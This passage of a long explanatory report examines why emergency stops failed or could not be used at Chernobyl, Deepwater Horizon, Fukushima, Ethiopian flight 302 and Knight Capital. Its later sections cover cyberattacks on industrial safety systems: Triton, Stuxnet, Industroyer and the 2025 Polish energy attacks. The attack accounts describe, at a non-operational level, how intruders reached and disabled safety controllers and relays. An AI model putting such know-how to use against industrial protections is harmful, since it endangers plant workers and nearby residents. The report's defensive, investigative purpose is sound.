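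The withdrawn rods started down together. At the bottom of the core, the graphite pushed out the water and raised the reactivity, while the absorbing sections had barely entered at the top. The rods needed about 18 seconds to insert fully, compared with less than 3 seconds for most of the stroke at Browns Ferry. If more rods had already been partly inserted, their absorbing sections would have started deeper in the core and offset the effect of the graphite.

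The timeline published by Nuclear Engineering International puts the first alarms for a rapid power rise at 01:23:43, three seconds after the button was pressed, when the power had risen from about 200 megawatts to more than 530. The extra heat boiled more of the cooling water, and because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the power climbed faster. Fuel began to rupture, and an explosion destroyed the reactor within several seconds of the button press. An entry in the operating log for 01:24 describes severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

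Whether the rods started the runaway is still in dispute. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives two explanations. One is that the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water had already caused boiling at the bottom of the core, so the button was pressed too late and made things worse. The other is that the rods triggered the surge. Both explanations involve the same design weakness, but the reactor might have survived if nobody had pressed the button at that moment only if the second is correct.

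The official account changed as more information came out. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisory group wrote *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986) after a meeting in Vienna, and relied heavily on what Soviet experts had presented there. The report emphasised the operators' breaches of the rules and included little about the effect of the emergency rods. The chairman of a later Soviet commission told Nuclear Engineering International that his team compared this account with the safety regulations in force when the reactor was designed.

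The advisory group's second report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), gave much more weight to the design, including the rods, their slow insertion and the effect of steam on reactivity. It also withdrew some of the charges against the operators, because the rules at the time did not forbid everything the first report had counted as a violation. Tests at another RBMK plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had revealed the problem with the rods in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it at Chernobyl. The operators knew the 15-rod minimum mainly as a limit for controlling the power, and nobody had made clear to them that the emergency button also depended on it.

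The revision did not settle the argument over blame. The IAEA noted in its description of the second report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), that its advisers stood by their general conclusions about the causes. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, objected in *Nuclear Engineering International* that the experts were still explaining to the station staff what had destroyed their reactor. He argued that a reactor that could explode under conditions its operators could not avoid had to be banned from operating. Dyatlov had a personal interest in this conclusion, but the Ignalina tests support his central point that the fault existed before his crew arrived.

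The case also shows a limit of any average probability of failure on demand. The same rods could shut the reactor down normally when enough of them were already in the core, so earlier successful shutdowns gave the crew no information about what the button would do with nearly every rod withdrawn.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 when oil and gas entered the well. At about 21:40, drilling mud began pouring onto the rig. The crew closed parts of the blowout preventer that seal around the drill pipe, but gas already above the preventer kept rising. The first explosion followed at about 21:49.

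According to most reconstructions, a crew member on the bridge pressed the disconnect button at about 21:56, seven minutes after that explosion. The button should have closed the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the pipe and seal the well, and then released the rig. The rig stayed attached, probably because the explosion had damaged the cables that carried the command to the seabed.

The preventer also had an automatic deadman system, meant to close the same ram if the rig's power, communications and hydraulic pressure all failed. Two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each do this on battery power. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, found faults in both. The blue pod had disconnected wires and a drained battery, which left it unable to act. In the yellow pod, the valve that starts the ram had two coils for redundancy, but the wiring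 was reversed, so they would have worked against each other.

The yellow pod probably worked anyway because one of its batteries was also flat, which left one coil without power and let the other open the valve unopposed. By this account, the ram closed on the night of the accident only because the second fault cancelled the first, and replacing the flat battery without fixing the wiring error would have disabled the pod.

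The ram closed but did not seal the well, because the drill pipe had buckled and moved off centre. CSB (2014) describes this kind of buckling as a danger that most of the industry did not recognise. It happens when the pressure is much higher inside the pipe than outside, a condition called effective compression, according to Hart Energy's *CSB Applies New Term To Explain Macondo Drillpipe Buckling*. The pipe can then bend even if no weight is pressing down on it. The closing blades punctured the pipe instead of cutting it cleanly, and oil and gas escaped through the hole. Eleven people died, 17 were seriously injured, and the well flowed for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*.

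Other investigators disagree about the timing. Some had concluded that the ram did not close on 20 April at all (Mufson, 2014, *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures*, *The Washington Post*). According to the trade magazine *Drilling Contractor*, earlier investigators also found that the pipe had bent, but assumed it happened days later. The evidence is hard to date because emergency crews worked on the preventer with underwater robots before anyone could recover and examine it.

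The disagreement matters for prevention. If the ram first closed days later, the main failure was in the deadman system, which might have sealed the well that night with sound wiring and fresh batteries. If the CSB is right, the pipe buckled within the first minutes, and even if the crew had pressed the disconnect button promptly, the ram might have closed on the same bent pipe. Checking the batteries would then leave the larger danger in place, since closing a preventer on any flowing well could create the pressure difference that bends the pipe.

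Routine tests were poorly suited to finding either problem. Crews normally test a ram using the rig's own controls and power, so the test can succeed even with flat batteries and a miswired deadman circuit. They also don't test it on a buckled pipe with a well flowing through it. Reproducing those conditions would come close to creating a blowout, so some faults in emergency equipment appear only in a real emergency. However, a technician could have checked the batteries and wiring on deck by cutting the power and testing each pod and coil separately.

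### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports, like the counts of failed valves and blowout preventer parts, leave out most successful shutdowns. American plants had hundreds of automatic scrams in 1983, an average of four per reactor, while the two failures at Salem led to several investigations and a new federal rule. The NRC's 2003 assessment found no complete failure of a reactor trip system since 1984.

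Some failures also go unrecorded. The staff at Salem would probably never have discovered the failure of 22 February if the breakers had opened normally three days later. A prompt manual trip protects the reactor but can hide the failure of the automatic one, so the record of a plant with alert operators may make its equipment look more reliable than it is.

Investigators also start from an accident and work back to its causes, which makes any fault they find look important. Investigators found miswired controls and flat batteries in the Macondo preventer when they took it apart after its recovery from the seabed. To judge how much those faults added to the risk, they would need to know how common the same faults were in preventers on rigs that had no blowout, and an accident report doesn't include that comparison.

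## Accidents in which people could not reach or use the stop

People lost control at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and at the trading firm Knight Capital even though the stop worked or could have worked, unlike the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon. At Fukushima, workers could not reach the valves they needed after the shutdown. The pilots of flight 302 used the right switches, but doing so cut off their powered trim. Knight's staff did not know what to switch off.

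### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1

Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a scram. A standard approximation for this decay heat, as a share of full power, is

0.062 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where t is the time since the scram and T is how long the reactor ran before it, both in seconds. After a year of running, decay heat is about 6 per cent of full power one second after the scram, 1 per cent after an hour and 0.4 per cent after a day. Unit 1 produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. An hour after a scram it still had to get rid of about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away some 30 tonnes of water an hour.

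The IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events* covers 11 and 12 March 2011 almost minute by minute. These are the main steps:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | An earthquake trips the reactor and cuts the outside power. All control rods are in within about a minute. |
| 14:52 | Both emergency condensers start automatically. |
| 15:34 | Operators close a valve to pause the cooling. |
| 15:37 | A tsunami floods the generators or their switchgear. Battery power fails over the next minutes. |
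| 18:18 | Some indicator lamps work again. Operators reopen the condenser valves. |
| 18:25 | The steam from the condenser stops, and operators close a valve again. |
| 20:50 | A diesel fire pump runs, but the reactor pressure is too high for it. |
| 21:51 | Radiation turns workers back from the reactor building. |
| 23:50 | The first pressure reading from the containment since the blackout is above its design limit. |
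| 00:06 | The site superintendent orders preparations for venting. |
| 09:15 | A team partly opens the first vent valve by hand. |
| 09:32 | A second team turns back before reaching the other valve. |
| 14:30 | The other valve opens, and the pressure starts to fall. |
| 15:36 | An explosion wrecks the reactor building. |

The emergency condensers needed no pump. Steam from the reactor passed through pipes in a tank of cool water, condensed and ran back down into the reactor. The operators had shut down one condenser and were switching the other on and off, because their rules did not allow the reactor to cool faster than 55°C an hour. They closed the second condenser's valve for the last time three minutes before the blackout.

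Even an open first valve might not have been enough. When some of the lamps came back on, the operators found that a second valve on the same condenser, normally open, had also closed. They inferred that a circuit for detecting broken pipes had isolated the condenser when its battery power failed. Isolation is fail-safe when a pipe is leaking, but here it cut off the cooling of a reactor that had already shut down.

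For more than two hours, nobody in the control room could see the position of these valves. According to TEPCO, the plant's owner, the lights, indicator lamps and alarms gradually faded out. Emergency lighting remained on the unit 1 side of the shared control room, but the unit 2 side was completely dark. At 17:15, engineers estimated that the water would fall to the top of the fuel within an hour.

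When the operators reopened the valves at 18:18, steam came out of the condenser's exhaust for a few minutes and then stopped. They suspected an empty tank, a broken line or closed valves inside the containment, and shut the condenser off again. This was a reasonable precaution against a leak, but if the condenser could still work, shutting it off removed the reactor's only cooling.

Other ways of getting water into the reactor depended on its pressure. The fire pump could push against about 8 bar, and at 20:07 the reactor was at 69 bar. At 22:00 a water gauge that workers had connected to spare batteries showed the water 55 centimetres above the top of the fuel and rising, and the plant passed this on to the government. Ten minutes earlier, workers entering the reactor building had received 0.8 millisieverts in ten seconds, a rate that would use up their emergency limit of 100 millisieverts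 in about 20 minutes. That dose was hard to reconcile with a reading that the fuel was covered, and the IAEA calls later readings from the gauges questionable.

Pressure was also rising in the containment, the steel vessel around the reactor. To keep it from bursting, the crew also had to release steam and radioactive gas through two vent valves that normally opened by remote control. Without power, the operators had to work out a manual procedure from drawings. The first team set out nine hours after the order to prepare. Radiation caused part of the delay, but plant staff also waited for ministers to agree to the venting and announce it, and for confirmation that nearby residents had left.

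Two men opened the first valve a quarter of the way and received 25 millisieverts each. The second team entered the room below the reactor but turned back because they expected to exceed their dose limit. One of them had already received 106 millisieverts. The control room did not send the third team. Three attempts to open the second valve remotely with leftover air pressure also failed. Workers finally opened it using a small air compressor they had found in a subcontractor's office.

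By then the venting was too late to save the fuel. TEPCO later acknowledged that the core had mostly melted by 8 a.m. (Lincoln Daily News, 2011). The explosion that afternoon damaged the hoses and cables that workers had finished laying minutes before, so seawater did not start flowing into the reactor until 7:04 p.m.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

A Boeing 737 MAX left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Just after lift-off, the left sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air malfunctioned. It soon showed 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. The aeroplane's MCAS software (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down when that angle appears too steep, acted on the faulty reading.

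MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged flap on the back of the stabilizer. For longer adjustments they trim, tilting the whole stabilizer with an electric motor so they don't have to keep pulling. The stabilizer's position runs from 0 units, fully nose-down, to 17, and this aircraft took off at 5.6.

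The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed. At 05:40:00, MCAS ran the trim nose-down for nine seconds, to 2.1 units, and the captain was soon pulling back on the control column with a force of about 40 kilograms. He briefly trimmed nose-up, and five seconds after he stopped, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. He interrupted it with the trim switches on his control wheel and brought the stabilizer back to 2.3 units. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and at about 05:40:38 they used them to switch off the trim motor.

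The cutout worked as designed. When MCAS gave another nose-down command five seconds later, the stabilizer did not move. But it had stopped at 2.3 units, far below its earlier setting, and the motor that could have raised the setting was now off. On earlier 737s, the pilots could disconnect the automatic trim and keep their own electric trim, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, either switch on the MAX disabled both. The remaining control was a wheel beside each pilot's knee, connected to the stabilizer by cables.

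At 05:41:46, the captain asked whether the trim was working (AVweb, *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*). The first officer offered to try it manually and reported after eight seconds that it was not (The Air Current, *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations*).

Air loads held the stabilizer in place. It was tilted to push the nose down, while the pilots' pull on the column held the elevator the other way. The opposing forces loaded the screw that moves the stabilizer and made the wheel harder to turn. Air loads also grow roughly with the square of speed. In simulations reported by FlightGlobal, a trade magazine, pilots could not move the wheel by hand above 220 knots with the stabilizer as far out of position as it was on this flight. The aircraft was flying at 340 knots, where the loads are about 2.4 times as high, and the crew would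 have needed about 40 turns of the wheel.

The investigators also tried the wheel on a test rig, in milder conditions than those of the accident because the rig could not reproduce a stabilizer that far out of position. Nobody could turn the wheel with one hand, and turning it with two took a force of 14 to 18 kilograms, according to the result Magnis quotes in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on a pilots' forum.

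Slowing down would have helped, but the engines stayed near take-off thrust for most of the flight. The pilots could also have reduced the load on the screw by pulling less hard, but that would have let the nose drop. They were only about 450 metres above the airfield when they used the cutout, and the nose already fell whenever only one of them was pulling.

The switches stayed in the cutout position until 05:43:11. The recorders then show electric trim working again, so the crew had almost certainly turned the motor back on. They trimmed up briefly, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the stabilizer down to 1 unit. The aircraft was diving at more than 40 degrees when the recordings ended, 23 seconds after that push began, and everyone on board died.

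The Ethiopian investigators named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause of the crash and called them unrecoverable, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disagreed that recovery was impossible, arguing that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported the NTSB's comments.

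France's accident investigation agency, the BEA (2023), accepts the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but says the analysis of the crew lacks detail, especially for the minute or so before MCAS first activated. According to FlightGlobal, the BEA says the crew did not work through the relevant checklists, used the autopilot when the procedures advised against it, left the thrust high and made too little use of the electric trim.

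The recorder data support part of this criticism. The captain's trim switches could override MCAS, so holding them longer before the cutout would have brought the stabilizer much closer to its earlier position. Lower thrust would have made the wheel easier to turn. But this does not show that an ordinary crew would have managed it. After an earlier MAX crash in Indonesia, regulators had told airlines to give pilots written instructions on runaway trim but had not required formal training. The pilots also had to remember the right order of actions while a false stall warning shook the column and their instruments disagreed.

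The investigators were partly answering different questions. The NTSB claimed only that a procedure would have saved the aircraft, which could be true even if few crews would have carried it out in time. The states involved also had their own interests, since Boeing is an American company and the Ethiopian state owns the airline. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the American and French agencies complained that Ethiopia had left their comments out of the report, in breach of international rules.

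### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software began buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered, and did not stop for about 45 minutes. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

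The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It ran on eight servers. Knight had written new code for a programme starting that day on the New York Stock Exchange, and a technician had copied it to only seven of the servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched on Power Peg, so marked orders arriving at the eighth server activated it again.

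Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved that counter elsewhere in the software without retesting the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. From 212 customer orders, it generated over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the software ran.

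Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account meant for unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. Knight's main risk monitor did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

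The technicians kept the router connected to the market while they looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the reused marker then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to the previous version is a common first response to a bad software update, but here the older version contained the fault. Disconnecting all of SMARS would have stopped the trades without anyone having to understand them.

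The SEC's rule on market access requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a set size or a set amount of the firm's capital. It found several of Knight's controls missing or inadequate:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, which would have exposed the fault at once.
- No limit on the firm's total exposure could automatically block further orders.
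- Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a system from the market.
- Nobody had to check a colleague's installation of new code on the router.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks began trading one Monday with leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule.

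### Time, knowledge and the cost of stopping

| | Fukushima unit 1 | Ethiopian 302 | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About two and a half hours from blackout until the fuel was expected to be uncovered | Under four minutes from the first MCAS command to the end of the recording | 89 minutes of unread warnings, then 45 minutes of trading |
| What people knew | The reactor had shut down, but not whether the condenser was cooling it | The trim was at fault and the cutout switches would stop it | Something was trading wrongly, but not which system or why |
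| What stopping took away | The reactor's own output, leaving cooling and valves dependent on other power | The pilots' electric trim | The handling of customers' orders through SMARS |

The crew with the least time used its stop soonest, 38 seconds after the first MCAS command. They had a name for the problem and a switch for it. Knight's staff had far longer and faced no physical danger, but nobody had decided beforehand when to shut down the whole system. A shutdown would also have lost Knight some business, which may have made fixing only the fault more attractive.

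In all three cases, danger remained after the stop. Fukushima's reactors were still producing decay heat, flight 302's stabilizer was still badly positioned, and Knight still held billions of dollars of shares when the orders ended. Each case needed further work, and at Fukushima and on the aircraft that work depended on power that was no longer available.

### How reliably people respond to alarms

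Engineers have tried to put numbers on the effect of time pressure. The best-known set is in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983). It estimates the chance that a control room crew has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event after a given time:

| Time since the first clear signal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed it |
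|---|---|
| 1 minute | practically certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

Carrying out the response takes extra time. The figure for ten minutes matches HSE's one in ten and supports the NRC staff's reluctance to rely on operators any earlier.

These figures rest largely on expert judgement, and they assume trained people with written procedures and working instruments. According to the table, a crew with 45 minutes should almost never fail, yet Knight's staff did not find the fault in that time. The pilots identified theirs in well under a minute. In both cases, preparation seems to have mattered more than the time available. At Fukushima, the blackout disabled the instruments needed for any diagnosis.

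Swain and Guttmann also estimated the effect of an alarm flood. They put an operator's chance of failing to respond to a single alarm at about 1 in 10,000. If ten alarms sound close together, the average chance of missing any particular one rises to about 1 in 20, and with more than 40 it is about 1 in 4.

People also learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which about nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real, so if a quarter were real, they answered about a quarter. The participants were students at a computer with nothing serious at stake, so the proportions may be different in a control room. But the habit is rational for anyone with other work to do, and it may help to explain why 97 error messages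 went unread.

An automatic cut-off would not have depended on anyone reading them. Knight's software already shut down trading for certain strategies of one trading group when losses passed a limit, but SMARS had no such cut-off.

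## The Triton attack and other attempts to disable safety systems

An automatic cut-off like the one Knight lacked is only useful if nobody has tampered with it. In 2017, intruders took over safety controllers at a petrochemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, using malware that investigators later called Triton. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written for the American research organisation MITRE, describes Triton as the first publicly reported malware to target a safety instrumented system. The attack was discovered because a mistake in the malware caused the plant to shut down.

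### Two unexplained trips

The plant used Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. In June 2017, one of them shut down part of the plant, although everything seemed to be working normally. E&E News, an American energy news service, reconstructed the events in 2019 from unpublished documents and interviews, many of them anonymous. By its account, Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

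The specialists had been called about what seemed to be a spurious trip, a common problem, so they looked for a malfunction in the device. Analysts now regard the June visit as a missed chance to find the intruders. According to the FBI's notice to industry, *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders had already used the malware that month.

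The second trip came at 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, when six controllers failed together and part of the complex shut down. Few staff were on duty because it was the Saudi weekend, and the engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. Rhysider explains in an episode of his podcast *Darknet Diaries* that the six controllers protected the burners and a sulfur recovery unit. The gases in that unit include hydrogen sulfide, which is flammable and can kill within moments.

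### The failed check

The controllers shut the plant down because they could no longer verify their own code. Under the fail-safe principle, a controller with a corrupted program should stop the process while it still can, because it may not act when it is needed later.

Jeffries and colleagues attribute the August shutdown to this failed validation check. The FBI adds that bugs in the malware caused the anomaly that the controllers detected. The two accounts are consistent, since the intruders made an error while altering the controllers' code and the check caught the result. A more careful alteration might have passed. Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed the malware's capability in test environments, so the check succeeded partly through luck.

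The trip protected the plant for the moment, but the team that supported the safety system did not at first recognise the failures as a security problem. Julian Gutmanis, an Australian specialist in industrial cyberattacks, told Rhysider that the plant first asked him to join a call about "mechanical issues" and said they were nothing serious. He became alarmed when he heard that the emergency shutdown had activated for no known reason and that there had been odd logins on a Friday night.

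By the time he and his colleague Naser Aldossary arrived, about two weeks after the shutdown, managers had decided to restart the plant because every idle day was expensive. The investigators were working in a running plant without knowing whether its last safeguard would work. Aldossary recalled going outside and wondering whether he should be breathing the air.

They suspected an insider or a contractor. The controllers' logs showed unauthorised changes, and the controllers' programs differed from the engineers' own copies in their inputs and outputs. On one of the engineers' computers, Aldossary noticed a folder named after a make of printer that the plant did not own. That computer also held the malware. The plant's good records of connections through its firewalls led the team to someone logging in from outside.

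The intruders were still active and, unlike a random fault, could react to the investigation and repairs. They deleted their tools from the engineers' computers, but the investigators had already made copies. When the plant changed its passwords and added a second login step, the intruders found a way to intercept the login codes, according to E&E News. The FBI says they later broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

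### A key in the wrong position

Each controller had a physical key switch that blocked new programs in the "run" position and let an engineer load them over the network in the "program" position. At least six controllers had been left in "program", and the intruders could alter only these.

The keys may have been left in the wrong position because changing it meant a ten-minute walk from the control room, and another walk to change it back after the work. Rhysider reports that operators received daily alerts about the wrong setting, cleared them and carried on. No harm had followed the alerts until then, much as with the false alarms that people in experiments learn to ignore.

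The FBI now advises plants to audit their keys and to display an alarm whenever a safety controller is in program mode. The Saudi plant apparently already had such an alarm. An alarm helps only if someone is required to act on it, for example by turning the key back before the shift ends.

The key also limited what the intruders could do remotely, because only a person standing at the controller could turn it. According to Jeffries and colleagues, the intruders had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They blame poor separation between the networks.

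### What a silent attack would have allowed

American prosecutors say in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that the intruders designed Triton to let the safety system work unsafely while appearing normal. If it had worked, the operators would have had no reason to worry until the plant next needed the safety system.

If gas had then leaked or pressure had risen past its limit, the controller would not have sent the command to close the valves, even if the sensors and valves had been working correctly. The operators would have had to notice the danger some other way and stop the process by hand in the time left.

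The intruders also might not have had to wait for an accident. E&E News reports that investigators concluded from the access to the safety system that the intruders had also breached the plant's normal controls. Someone who controls both systems can cause an emergency while the shutdown is disabled, and average failure rates don't account for this. Gutmanis described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide and explosions from high pressure and temperature.

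How much harm a successful attack would have done depends on protections that malware cannot alter. Jeffries and colleagues recommend mechanical protections such as relief valves for this reason. They also suggest that when a safety system is out of action, people should watch the process and be ready to trigger the shutdown themselves. The Saudi plant's operators could not have known to do this, because a successful attack would have given them no sign that the system was disabled.

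### The attribution record

Iran was the first suspect. Dark Reading (2018) reported that a researcher at CyberX, a security firm, pointed to timestamps he had reconstructed from the malware. A hacking group that analysts connect with the Iranian government had also probed the plant's networks. But timestamps are easy to forge, and another group could have been interested in the same oil company.

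In October 2018, FireEye, the American security firm whose subsidiary Mandiant had worked on the case, connected the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics in Moscow. Much of its evidence concerned an internet address registered to the institute, which someone had used to read about Triton, and an online name found in one of the group's tools. FireEye expressed high confidence in the connection. It inferred from the institute's staff and expertise that the institute had built Triton itself, but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence of this.

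The US Treasury was more direct, calling the institute "responsible for building customized tools that enabled the attack" in a statement quoted by Threatpost. It sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. The sanctions froze the institute's property under American jurisdiction and barred Americans from most dealings with it, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware* (2020).

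A grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021, and the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed the indictment on 24 March 2022. It accuses him of hacking the plant with others between May and September 2017 and causing two emergency shutdowns. It also alleges that between February and July 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. Gladkikh is charged with conspiring to damage an energy facility and with attempting to damage one, each of which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to commit computer fraud, which carries a maximum of five.

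The indictment is an allegation, and American law presumes Gladkikh innocent unless a court convicts him. The indictment does not name the plant. The British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, and earlier reports had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex, according to Hart Energy. The Treasury later sanctioned Gladkikh, the institute's director and a deputy director, SC Media reported.

### What the intruders wanted

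Nobody outside the group knows what its final step was supposed to be. Schneider and other investigators found the means to change what the safety controllers did, which could have served several purposes. They found no program for causing physical damage, according to Dark Reading.

The intruders probably wanted to do more than stop production, given how much work they did. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial security, told Dark Reading that there are much easier ways to shut down a plant, such as causing a condition that makes the safety system trip. Rob Lee, head of the security firm Dragos, thought the malware showed that the intruders were trying to remove the safety logic and that the crash was a mistake. E&E News's sources also believed the intruders wanted to keep their access and wait for the right moment.

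There is therefore strong evidence that the attackers wanted lasting, hidden control over the safety system, but weaker evidence that they had decided to cause an explosion. They may have wanted an option for a future conflict, or a live plant to practise on. The target is also odd, because relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017. One Moscow analyst doubted that anyone senior in the Kremlin would have ordered such an attack.

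Schneider released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018. In 2022, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and that someone could design a similar attack against other manufacturers' safety systems. ABB, one of Schneider's competitors, had given its own customers a similar warning within two weeks of the first public report on Triton.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian relays

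Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, was one of Triton's two well-known forerunners. It damaged the fast-spinning centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. According to Jeffries and colleagues, it targeted the code that controlled the centrifuges. Stuxnet spread widely, even to computers with no network connection, but carried out the later stages of its attack only where it found particular equipment.

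Langner found that an early version of Stuxnet also manipulated the system that protects the centrifuges from excess pressure, while the operators saw recorded readings from normal operation. Dean Weber, of the security firm Mocana, told Dark Reading that Stuxnet, not Triton, was the first attack on a safety system, since the machines were shaking themselves apart "and nobody saw it". Whether he is right depends partly on definitions, because a centrifuge's protection is not necessarily a separate safety instrumented system like the one in Saudi Arabia. In both cases, the attackers tried to hide the loss of protection from the operators.

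In December 2016, malware called Industroyer, or CrashOverride, knocked out a major substation north of Kyiv. It also had a component for disabling protective relays, which detect a fault on a power line and open a breaker to isolate it, but an error apparently kept that component from working. Analysts at Dragos later argued from the malware's design that the attackers expected engineers to restore power quickly without realising that the lines had lost their protection, and that this could have damaged equipment, although no such damage occurred.

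If the inference is right, the blackout was meant to get the operators to create the dangerous condition themselves. The US Department of Homeland Security still considered Triton the most advanced of the three, because it could directly control a safety system remotely.

### Poland, December 2025

The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 were much less secretive. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson.

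At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the equipment that grid operators use to monitor and control each site. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. In two cases, the attackers also disabled protective relays so that they could not be restarted. These relays act only when there is a fault, so power can keep flowing without them, but the site is less protected against the next fault. The attackers used an account that would have been closed if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

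Unlike the controllers in the Triton attack, these relays were visibly dead. A technician who inspects a dead relay knows to replace it, but has no such reason to replace a controller that reports a healthy status. The attackers in the Polish case were destroying whatever they could reach, and there is little sign that they chose the relays to cause a later accident.

At the large heat plant, security software stopped a program that was overwriting files on more than 100 computers. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, and that failed too. A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska was less alarmed about the attacks on the wind and solar farms, concluding that the Polish grid would have remained stable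 even if all 30 had stopped.

In January, the Polish government (2026) announced that there had been no blackout "or other negative consequences". In August, however, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed that the attackers had also stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They had switched the machines' controllers to stop and locked the staff out with new passwords.

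The staff began restoring the controllers at about 7:30 a.m., half an hour after the machines stopped, while the attackers were still in the network. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. The controllers were the plant's ordinary ones, and the analysis does not describe any attempt to attack a separate safety system.

Attribution was again disputed at first. CERT Polska found that the attackers' network of hijacked devices largely matched one used by a group known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. American prosecutors had linked the group to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) in an indictment unsealed on the same day as Gladkikh's. The Slovak security firm ESET instead saw similarities between the malware and earlier work by Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, according to Reuters' *Polish officials blame Russian domestic spy agency for Dec 29 cyberattacks*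 (2026).

One of the two findings rests on the attackers' infrastructure and the other on their code, and another group could borrow either. In July 2026, Britain and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16, according to SC Media UK's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB*. CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller heat plant.

### What forensic evidence can show

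Even to find out which machines an intruder reached, investigators need surviving records. Staff at the smaller Polish plant reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The attackers wrecked the device they had used to enter the plant and reset others along their route. The investigation took more than three months, and The Record reports that it succeeded only because one router ran older software that kept its log through a reset.

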